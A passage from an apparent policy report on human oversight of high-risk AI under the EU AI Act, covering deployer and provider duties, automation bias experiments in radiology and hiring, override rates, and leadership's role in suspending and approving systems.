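In normal use, the hospital's reports feed the provider's post-market monitoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The provider needs the invented department's monthly miss counts for this, but Article 26(5) requires the hospital to pass on information only "where relevant", so a provider that wants monthly figures should ask for them.

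Each provider must also have a written monitoring plan. The Commission originally had to prescribe a template, but since the July amendments it only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules begin to apply to exam-marking systems. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the change lets providers fit the plan to their own organisation. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which the Act does not require providers to show to their customers, so a hospital that wants to know what the provider does with its figures has to ask.

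The hospital must suspend use of the system once it has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk. It does not have to prove a fault or wait for the provider to confirm one. A single missed bleed would rarely be enough, because the instructions already predict some misses, but a doubling of misses across the department, from 25 to 50 in a quarter, almost certainly would be. The Act leaves the hospital's leadership to decide who may order the suspension, and it does not specify what must happen before use can resume.

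Read literally, the duty covers only risks that arise when the hospital follows the instructions for use. If the instructions call for a recheck after a change of scanner and the hospital skipped it, the hospital has broken Article 26(1) and should stop using the system for that reason. If the instructions do not mention scanners, the hospital has used the software correctly, and the provider and the authority learn from its report that the instructions are incomplete. A hospital will often not know at first which case applies, but suspending use and reporting are right in both.

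A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as a death, serious harm to somebody's health or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must inform the provider first, probably because the provider can warn other customers and has its own deadline to meet. The provider must normally report to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died. For medical devices, Article 73 limits these reports to breaches of fundamental rights obligations, because medical device law has its own reporting system for harm to patients. The law firm A&O Shearman describes the Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting, published in September 2025, in *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

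The provider must investigate a serious incident, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific requirement to report the result. The hospital that reported the incident might therefore never learn what went wrong. The hypothetical quality lead would have to decide whether to recommend restarting the software without knowing whether the cause still existed.

### When the deployer becomes the provider

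Under Article 25, a deployer that rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes a system can take on the provider's duties. These are heavy for a hospital or university and include a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment, CE marking (the label that declares a product to meet EU rules) and, for most uses listed in Annex III, registration in an EU database. The original supplier is then no longer the provider of that specific system.

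Rebranding is the easiest case to recognise. If a hospital group puts its own logo on the head-scan software, it becomes the provider, although it may agree by contract that the original company will keep doing the provider's work.

Modification is harder to judge. The Act treats a change as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The instructions must list the changes the provider planned, so they are the first place to check. A hospital that adjusts the alert threshold within the range given there should not become the provider, but it may if its IT department retrains the software on local scans. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the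 AI Act* (2026) by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

The original supplier must tell the new provider about known failure modes and give it documentation and technical access, including for testing and validation. It can still protect its trade secrets and intellectual property. It does not have to help if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

This exception may remove most of the help for organisations that repurpose a general chatbot. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. If the supplier has not excluded them, it is already the provider of a high-risk system, and a university that marks exams with the chatbot is an ordinary deployer. If the supplier has excluded them, the university becomes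 the provider and has no claim to the supplier's help. On this reading, the duty to cooperate would matter mainly for rebranded and modified systems, and for narrow products whose suppliers never considered a high-risk use. A university should therefore read the supplier's exclusions before building on a chatbot.

### What providers disclose in practice

The evidence comes mostly from radiology and concerns what companies publish. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) examined 14 CE-marked AI products for radiology, all in the second-highest risk class for medical devices. They searched the companies' websites, scientific publications and the EU's medical device database for answers to 55 questions about each product's development, testing, ethics and limits. They gave one point for complete information and half a point for partial information. Scores ranged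 from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%, or 16 points out of 55. Information about training data and limitations in use was often missing.

These scores reflect what a hospital can find out before contacting the company. Customers may receive more, since medical device law already requires instructions for use. The sample is small, and Fehr and colleagues designed the questionnaire themselves. Even so, a hospital comparing products before choosing one will find little on the points that overseers need most.

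Published research on such products is becoming more common. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, counted 173 CE-marked products in 2023 and found peer-reviewed evidence for 66% of them, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Only 31% had evidence that went beyond technical quality and diagnostic accuracy, such as effects on doctors' decisions. For the third with no peer-reviewed evidence, a hospital would have to rely on what the company told it.

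Education software is unlikely to do better, because its makers have not had to meet anything like medical device law. Some providers may also be unable to disclose what overseers need. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank on a design for software that ranks job applicants using another company's language model. They turned the Act's requirements into a checklist and looked for answers that the provider could not give without the model's supplier. They argue that the employer would struggle to oversee the system without this information. They analysed only one design and did not measure what suppliers disclose.

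Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access that the provider needs. The hospital or school that uses the system is not a party to this agreement.

### Filling the gaps by contract

Contracts matter because the Act gives customers little they can enforce themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it contains no private right of action. A school that receives poor instructions can complain to the market surveillance authority, but it cannot sue the provider for breaching the Act. If the provider has promised good instructions in the contract, the school can enforce that promise.

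For some purchases, the contract may be the buyer's only source of rights against the supplier. Under the July amendments, the exemption for older systems depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market. A private clinic that buys diagnostic software in 2029 could therefore receive a copy of a model first sold in 2027. If the design has not changed significantly, the provider would owe the clinic nothing under Article 13. Medical device law would still require some instructions, but not the AI Act's list of oversight measures.

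Public buyers can start from the EU's model contractual clauses for the procurement of AI, which a Commission-supported network of public buyers updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. In the high-risk version, the supplier promises the buyer that it will meet many of the Act's requirements, including those on documentation, logging, transparency and human oversight. The clauses are voluntary and form a schedule to a larger contract, so the buyer still has to settle matters such as payment, liability and intellectual property separately. The 2025 version predates the July 2026 amendments, so buyers should check its references to the Act. Private schools and clinics can also use the wording.

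A small buyer may be unable to negotiate a long schedule. The gaps described above suggest a few terms that are worth asking for first:

- notice before each update, with the provider's new test results;
- logs in a form that the buyer can open and count without help;
- the outcome of any investigation into an incident that the buyer reported;
- the right to suspend the system for safety reasons without penalty;
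- written approval of any change to the oversight measures.

### When a supplier will not cooperate

The best time to find out whether a supplier will cooperate is before signing the contract. A school can ask for the complete instructions for use and send two or three written questions, such as how the system performed on essays by second-language writers. A supplier that cannot answer them at this stage is unlikely to do so later. Small schools can also buy together, for example through their municipality, which gives them more bargaining power and lets them share the cost of legal advice.

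Public authorities can also check the EU database. Article 26(8) forbids them to use a high-risk system if they find that it should be registered there but is not, and requires them to inform the provider or distributor. A municipal school can look up an exam-marking system in a few minutes. The database will not help with the head-scan software, because the registration duty covers systems listed in Annex III, not medical devices as such.

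A school that has already bought the system can test it on work whose correct result it knows, such as last year's essays. A small test can expose a bad system, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to leave unchecked. If the system makes no serious error on *n* essays, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 50 essays with no serious error, the rate could still be as high as 6%, or 18 pupils in a year group of 300.

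If the provider does not respond to a suspected risk, the school can inform the distributor instead, but it must also inform the market surveillance authority and suspend use. A report to the authority may achieve more than the school's own requests, because the authority can demand documentation and data from the provider and order corrective action. If the instructions are missing altogether, the school cannot show that it follows them and should go back to marking by hand.

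## What frontline professionals can and cannot oversee

A school with a helpful supplier and complete instructions can still let wrong marks through, because the teacher checking them has many essays to get through. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the Act does not define these terms, and what is necessary depends on the system and the workplace. The table gives invented examples for three professions.

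| Condition | Nurse with a triage tool | Radiologist with head-scan software | Teacher with exam-marking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can see that a patient is sicker than the ranking suggests | Can read the scan without the software | Can mark the essay without the system |
| Training | Knows which patients the tool ranks badly, such as infants | Knows that an unflagged scan may still show a small bleed | Has practised on essays that the system marked wrongly |
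| Authority | May move a patient up the queue | May report against the software and reorder the queue | May change a mark |
| Support | Has time to look at a patient twice, and a doctor to call | Has enough time per scan, and a colleague for a second opinion | Has paid hours for re-marking |

Competence is the ability to do the job without the system, while training prepares someone to work with a particular system. An experienced radiologist is already competent when the software arrives but has not been trained to use it. That training can include more than a lecture on how the software works. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, recommends that clinicians practise on deliberately wrong recommendations. It also suggests that they make their own assessment before they see the system's, and pause when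 its output conflicts with what they find at the bedside.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that overseers are effective only if they have all of the following:

- causal power, meaning that they can change what the system does or what follows from it;
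- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention and a clear head;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk and give other interests their proper weight.

Oversight can be more or less effective, and how much power or knowledge an overseer needs depends on the system. For software that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it may be enough if the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. The overseer of a factory robot might need a stop button.

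The two lists overlap. Authority gives an overseer causal power, while competence and training give epistemic access. Support comes closest to self-control, if it includes rest and a manageable caseload. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the Act because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, it regulates people's actions rather than their motives.

Frontline professionals can easily have the training to oversee an AI system but lack the authority to correct it. Suppose a nurse has completed a course on the triage tool and sees that it has ranked a feverish infant too low. Under the hospital's protocol, only the doctor in charge may change the order, and the doctor is busy resuscitating another patient. A second course would not help, because the nurse already knows what to do. The hospital could instead allow nurses to move patients up the queue but not down.

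A teacher may not have time to check every mark an AI system gives. Marking 120 essays at 15 minutes each takes 30 hours. If the school allows four hours for checking the system's marks, the teacher has two minutes per essay, which is too little to judge an argument. The teacher could properly re-mark only 16 essays in that time, so the school would do better to choose those 16 carefully, for example from essays marked near the pass line.

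Overseers may also have authority only on paper. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may leave a wrong output alone if they doubt they can explain the override. They also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the workplace ignores by default. In a drone-oversight experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash, than participants who had one.

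An overseer can have the wrong intentions without acting in bad faith. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a manager has to invite the best candidates to interview and prevent unfairness by the software that ranks them. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests, and suggests that satisfying work makes the right intentions more likely. An employer can do more by giving the two duties to different people.

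### Automation bias in experiments

Overseers who formally meet all these conditions may still accept wrong outputs because of automation bias, which causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a radiologist follows a wrong flag and reports a bleed that is not there. In an error of omission, the radiologist overlooks a real bleed because the software did not flag it.

The largest effects come from an experiment on breast screening, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale for suspected cancer, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figure for very experienced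 radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures to clinical practice, because the researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong in 30% of the later cases, which would be a poor record for a real product. A more reliable system would mislead doctors less often, but each error might be harder to catch. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because people can rationally turn their attention elsewhere.

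Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) used a real system and a stronger design. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for ruptures of a knee ligament on 200 MRI scans, once with AI and once without, in random order and at least 14 days apart. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. They still made 290 errors in 8,000 readings with AI, and the researchers attributed 132 of these (45.5%) to automation bias, because the clinician had been right without AI but wrong after seeing an incorrect AI diagnosis. A few of these errors may instead reflect inconsistency between two readings of a difficult scan.

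The 45.5% is often quoted alone, which can make the clinicians look like worse overseers than the rest of the data shows. The AI was right in 90.9% of readings, so clinicians and AI together did better than either did alone. In the 9.1% of readings where the AI was wrong, the clinicians still gave the right diagnosis about 67% of the time. Without AI they had been right on about 77% of the same readings, so they would have avoided some of the remaining errors if they had never seen its answer.

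Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them that low-confidence diagnoses were unreliable. The screen also showed the AI's confidence each time. The clinicians still made more mistakes on scans with low-confidence diagnoses, and the 20 interviewed afterwards all denied that the AI had misled them. The test differed from ordinary practice because the clinicians examined no patients and looked for only one kind of injury.

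Smaller studies had similar results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain with and without AI, and half of the cases included a false alarm. The false alarms influenced the radiologists' findings, and less experienced radiologists also recommended more follow-up than they did without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy well below what they achieved without help. It adds that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, and that explanations do not reliably prevent this.

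### Whether professionals correct discriminatory advice

Overseers also have to notice unfairness, which a single case seldom reveals. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct it. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

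The applicants were 528 real members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game that showed how much borrowed money they would return. The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" AI used neither characteristic. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the generic AI (477 people), the fair AI (474) or no AI (460). Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Those with the generic AI learned in advance that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

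The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

The discriminatory advice still changed the outcome. Professionals slightly favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also moved choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices to the same extent with and without AI.

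Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithms, rather than automation bias. More importantly, the professionals distrusted the two systems about equally, which neither label captures. Distrust protects applicants only if professionals distrust bad advice more than good advice, and here they did not, even though the researchers had told them which kind of AI they were using.

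Interviews with 13 participants suggest some reasons. They saw their role as representing their employer, and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also lacked support. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. The experiment is further from real work than the knee study, because professionals were paid a few euros to judge applicants from six characteristics. They never met the applicants, although they thought they were better than an AI at judging a person's individual situation.

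### Evidence from everyday work

In real workplaces, professionals often override AI, and their overrides do not always improve decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports a trial in which judges followed a risk score's recommendation 70% of the time. Other court studies found frequent overrides. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, possibly because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had. The review also cites evidence that bias against Black defendants may explain some overrides.

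Information that the system lacks may explain other successes. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written before the Act's adoption, mentions child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. In the writers' own experiment, by contrast, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. A social worker may know things about a family that are not in the data, whereas a participant in an experiment often has little more information than the system. If this explains the difference, a teacher who has taught a pupil all year is in a better position to question the pupil's mark than an examiner who sees one anonymous essay.

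People do not necessarily intervene where they are most needed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

Workload can make this worse. In an experiment by Hua, Hancock and Carragher, listed in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), people comparing faces relied more on automation under time pressure. But according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, large trials such as the MASAI breast screening trial suggest that AI can reduce radiologists' workload by up to 44% in some kinds of screening without lowering the detection rate. The hospital decides whether the time saved goes to difficult cases or to more patients.

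There is less evidence on training in real use. In rural Kenya, 50 health workers were trained and certified before they supervised a language model that gave advice on newborn care. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support* reports that they used it for 550 babies in four facilities. Independent experts rated 75% of its recommendations correct and another 15% partly correct, which leaves about one in ten for the supervisors to catch. The evaluation credits the coaching and human oversight with part of the project's success. But the study was at an early stage and does not show how many wrong recommendations the training helped the health workers stop.

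### What an override rate can and cannot show

The simplest figure a hospital or school can collect on its overseers is the override rate, the share of outputs they reject or change. Few researchers publish it. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, and four of them reported override rates for alerts, which ranged from 12% to 38%.

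An invented example shows why the override rate is hard to interpret. An exam-marking system gives 1,000 marks, of which 50 are wrong. Two teachers each review all of them and change 50, so both have an override rate of 5%. Assume that changing a wrong mark corrects it and changing a right mark makes it wrong.

| | Wrong marks corrected | Right marks spoiled | Wrong marks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
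| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Teacher A | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Teacher B | 10 | 40 | 80 |

Teacher A removes most of the errors, and the school would be better off without Teacher B's review, but the override rate does not show this difference.

When professionals override an AI, they are often wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after they saw an AI's answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They then accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 379 of those final diagnoses were correct. In the other 104 they kept to a different diagnosis, and only 33 were correct. Professors of otology rejected the AI's answer more often than junior doctors did, but were right in fewer than half of the cases where they rejected it.

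In the same study, the 104 rejections made up 20.8% of the disagreements but 8% of all assessments. A hospital that compares its own rejection rate with a published one therefore has to check that both use the same denominator.

Similar override rates can also result from different kinds of error. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, lists override rates of 21.6% for Viz.ai's head-scan product and 22.7% for Zebra Medical's. Viz.ai's missed more bleeds (15.0% against 9.1%), while Zebra Medical's raised more false alarms (8.3% against 3.9%). A radiologist overrides a false alarm with a click, but if the radiologist also overlooks a bleed the software missed, there is no override to count.

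Managers cannot tell from a falling override rate alone whether oversight has improved. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a method for showing how confident the AI was reduced overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%, and presents this as better agreement between clinicians and AI. That may well be right if the clinicians had been rejecting good advice, but the same fall would occur if they had stopped checking the advice.

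The override rate is more useful as a warning. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and overseers override 2%, at least 3% of all outputs are errors that got past them. So a low override rate can prove that oversight is failing, if the school knows the system's error rate from its own checks, but a high rate cannot prove that it works. A sudden change in the rate, for instance after an update, is also worth investigating, as is a large difference between two teachers marking similar essays.

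To find out whether overrides are right, somebody has to establish the correct answer for a sample of cases, including some where the overseer agreed with the system. If overseers also record their own judgement before seeing the system's output, as the ear study required, the school can see whom the system corrected and whom it misled. Recording judgements first takes more time, so it is realistic only for a sample.

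### Who has to counter automation bias

The Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, which makes providers responsible for helping overseers stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty is misplaced, or at least that providers should not bear it alone. They start from psychological research that links the bias to factors including tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability for the outcome and the social environment. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the hospital or school using the system controls most of the other factors.

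They see two risks in this mismatch. Providers may treat the duty as a notice requirement and only add a paragraph about automation bias to the instructions. Or providers may design systems that push people to override too often, because the Act mentions only over-reliance. Those unnecessary overrides would harm the deployer and the people the decisions affect.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose an interpretation that would close part of the gap. They read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that the "necessary" training and support include what an overseer needs to stay aware of automation bias. Deployers would then have a duty to act on the causes of that bias that they control. Laux and Ruschemeier call this reading plausible but not certain.

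They also doubt that awareness is the right target. Giving hospital radiologists fewer scans per hour makes automation bias less likely, but does not make anyone more aware of it. They therefore want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the measures can change with the evidence.

Enforcement is the weakest point. A single wrong decision rarely proves bias, since people also make mistakes for other reasons. When judging fairness, there may be no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. In their view, the most practical evidence is an expert's review of the working conditions and logs. For example, time stamps showing that a teacher approved 60 marks in three minutes would be hard to explain away.

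An organisation can also follow these rules and still break data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as such a decision if the final decision depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision may count as automated even when the overseer is aware of automation bias and both provider and deployer have met their duties under the Act. A benefits office whose caseworkers nearly always follow the score may therefore be at risk of breaching Article 22.

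Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Laux and Ruschemeier, but the experiments support their argument about awareness. The clinicians in the knee study and the professionals who used the generic AI were both warned, and neither warning was enough. Evidence for better remedies is limited. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps existing reviews, found that they mostly recommend measures against bias without assessing whether those measures work.

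It is less clear how far the duty should move to deployers, because some promising remedies depend on the provider. Wang and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI had withheld its diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. Clinicians would have avoided 41.7% of the errors attributed to automation bias and lost only 3.2% of the AI's helpful corrections. This was calculated from existing answers, not tested with clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, also found that withholding unreliable outputs can improve joint performance. Hospitals could not make such a change without the provider. In hiring, *Check the box!* found first evidence that organisational and technical design both matter. These results fit a shared duty better than one that rests mainly on the provider or the deployer.

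The wording of the Act allows for a shared duty. It would be odd to say that a teacher with two minutes per essay has the "necessary support", whether or not Article 26 mentions automation bias. If a provider's instructions for use state how many cases an overseer can properly check in an hour, the deployer's duty to follow the instructions covers that limit too. The gap that Laux and Ruschemeier describe therefore exists in the wording, but its effect is probably smaller than it first appears. Their focus on one bias also leaves out other problems. Sterz and colleagues find it out of place to name automation bias alone when exhaustion and other biases matter too, and the Joint Research Centre experiment shows that people can also ignore good advice.

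Doubts about enforcement are harder to answer. Bauer (2026), a compliance consultant, argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the ability to override a system can't be seen from outside and decays precisely when the system is good. A regulator can see that a hospital has appointed and trained somebody, but not whether that person catches errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways of checking in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist is cheap and might ask whether overseers know that they tend to over-rely on AI, a box the organisers of the knee study could have ticked. An empirical test measures whether overseers detect errors, but it takes expertise and money, and its results may not carry over to another workplace. The three researchers suggest combining the two, for example by testing where a checklist gives no clear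 result.

A small school could run a rough test of how well its teachers catch wrong marks. Once a year, it could add ten old essays with deliberately wrong marks to the pile that teachers review and count how many they correct, making sure that none of these marks reaches a pupil's record. If the teachers caught seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from about 35% to 93%. Several schools could get a more precise figure by pooling their results, but even a single school would learn something if its teachers caught only one.

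## What leadership decides and answers for

Teachers who catch only one of ten planted errors can do little about the result, because the head teacher, the school board or the municipality chose the marking system and set the number of essays they review and the hours they have for it. In doing so, leadership also decided, perhaps without realising it, how many errors the teachers could catch.

### Decisions that frontline staff cannot make

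The table lists six decisions that only leadership can make, with invented examples of what can happen when it does not make them.

| Decision | What can happen if leadership never makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to adopt the system | A free trial in one department turns into routine use |
| Which cases the system handles | Software bought for practice essays ends up marking final exams |
| How many outputs one person reviews | Reviewers check whatever they have time for |
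| What managers reward overseers for | Radiologists aim for more scans per hour, because managers already count those |
| Who may suspend use | A suspected fault waits for the next committee meeting |
| Who hears complaints | The teacher who approved a mark also judges the complaint about it |

Leaders often set the review workload by accident, when they calculate how much time a system will save. Suppose a school buys exam-marking software to save the 30 hours teachers spend marking 120 essays. Checking a mark properly takes about as long as marking the essay, so reviewing every essay uses up the 30 hours. Reviewing a quarter of the essays saves 22.5 hours but leaves 90 marks that no teacher has examined. That may be acceptable for practice essays, but for final grades the head teacher should have to justify it.

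Cutting experienced staff also weakens oversight. *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece by McClune (2026), describes companies that let senior people go to pay for AI and then hired them back as contractors to supervise it. McClune also cites a news report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost the work because they had used AI to grade. Both are anecdotes, but the second shows that a large volume of reviews can lead even people hired only to review to hand the work to AI.

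Managers also decide how much work an override takes. Having to justify each one in writing can discourage overrides, so a benefits office could instead ask for written reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the caseworker overrode the system.

Complaints can reveal faults as well as correct individual decisions. If five pupils complain to five teachers about the same fault, each may get a better mark without anyone noticing the pattern, so one person outside the classroom should receive every complaint. The AI Act supports this by requiring a deployer that has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment to describe its complaint mechanisms in it. Also, under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision based on most of the systems listed in Annex III can ask the deployer to explain the system's role. The school, as the deployer, must provide that explanation,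 even if a teacher writes it.

### Who may suspend the system

The AI Act requires a hospital to suspend a risky system but does not say who gives the order. In the invented radiology department, the faulty update adds 25 missed bleeds a quarter, or about two a week. If only a committee that meets monthly can suspend the software, up to eight more patients with a bleed may wait in the routine queue before the next meeting.

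If every radiologist could switch the software off for the whole department, and each of the twenty did so wrongly once every two years, the department would lose it ten times a year. A compromise is to let any radiologist stop it until the end of the shift, and to have a named manager or deputy, reachable at night, confirm or lift the suspension within hours. Restarting the software after a confirmed fault should require more evidence than stopping it did, and a different person should approve the restart.

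Suspending the software also takes priority away from the 200 of 250 bleeds that it still flags after the update. Article 26(5) has no explicit exception for a faulty system that still helps on balance, although a hospital could argue about how serious a risk must be before the duty applies. Before the first suspension, leadership therefore needs to arrange extra staff to read the queue, because without them managers have a good reason to keep a faulty system running.

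### Green's argument for justifying a system before adoption

Laws on human oversight tend to concentrate on the person who reviews the output. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this is a mistake. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts on algorithms in government, and found three approaches: restricting decisions made entirely by machines, stressing that officials keep their discretion, and requiring meaningful human input.

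Green's first objection is that the policies assume people can reliably tell good algorithmic advice from bad, when most of the research suggests they cannot. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect the algorithms to predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

The other objection is that an ineffective safeguard makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the quality of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. It still let judges use the scores to inform certain parts of a sentence, but not to determine them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there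 is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

Better overseers would not fully answer this objection. A perfect reviewer could correct every wrong match by a facial recognition system, but the system would still extend police surveillance. Good oversight might even make it harder to argue that the police should not use the system at all.

Green therefore wants agencies to justify a system in two stages before they adopt it. In the first, the agency writes a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. Some uses would be forbidden. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for the stakes involved. A trustworthy algorithm could do most of the work where rules settle the answer, such as scoring a multiple-choice test. An untrustworthy one should have no part in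 a decision that needs individual judgement. In between, people should decide by default, and the algorithm should help only where research shows that it improves their decisions.

Evidence on oversight would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. A plan for monitoring how staff use the system would follow. In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it. Green's model for a city is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology.

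The proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, but it faces several objections. Green defines human oversight as real-time oversight, meaning judgement at the moment of an individual decision. The evidence against real-time oversight does not count against a quality lead who compares miss rates every month, and Green's own plan for monitoring after adoption depends on that kind of work.

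A second objection is that unreliable overseers can still be worth having. The clinicians in the knee study accepted many wrong AI diagnoses, yet they were more accurate with AI than without it. Such a result would favour the software under Green's own test of whether decisions improve, and it weakens the general claim that human oversight fails.

Cost is a more practical difficulty. A village school cannot run experiments before it buys a marking system, though a municipality or a group of schools could run them and share the results. Review also takes time, and patients may go without a good tool while they wait. Existing human decisions never had to pass such a test. A private clinic has no city council to ask, and elected councillors may know little about the software. Green accepts that public participation in such decisions is still an open challenge.

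The AI Act adopts part of the idea by requiring public bodies and some private deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a study by the Spanish consumer federation, describes this as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. A school adopting a marking system would therefore judge its own reasons for doing so, with no public vote. Neither Article 26 nor Article 27 explicitly requires the school to test whether its teachers catch wrong marks.

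Data protection authorities have also moved towards Green's view without giving up on human oversight. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, published a report on flawed assumptions about oversight, summarised in the law firm Simmons & Simmons's *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Two months earlier, the Dutch authority had published guidance on meaningful human intervention in automated decisions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance applies to organisations that deploy the algorithms, so they have to make sure that reviewers can consider factors the algorithm leaves out.

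### How Canada ties approval to impact

In Canada, who must approve a system already depends on how much harm it could do. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support federal administrative decisions, such as whether somebody receives a benefit. It does not bind provincially run hospitals and schools. The official in charge of the programme, normally an assistant deputy minister, must complete a questionnaire, publish the results and meet the requirements for the system's impact level.

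The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has four levels. The table combines them with the requirements in the Government of Canada's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Impact | Score | Who approves the system (2024 draft) | Role of people (2024 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
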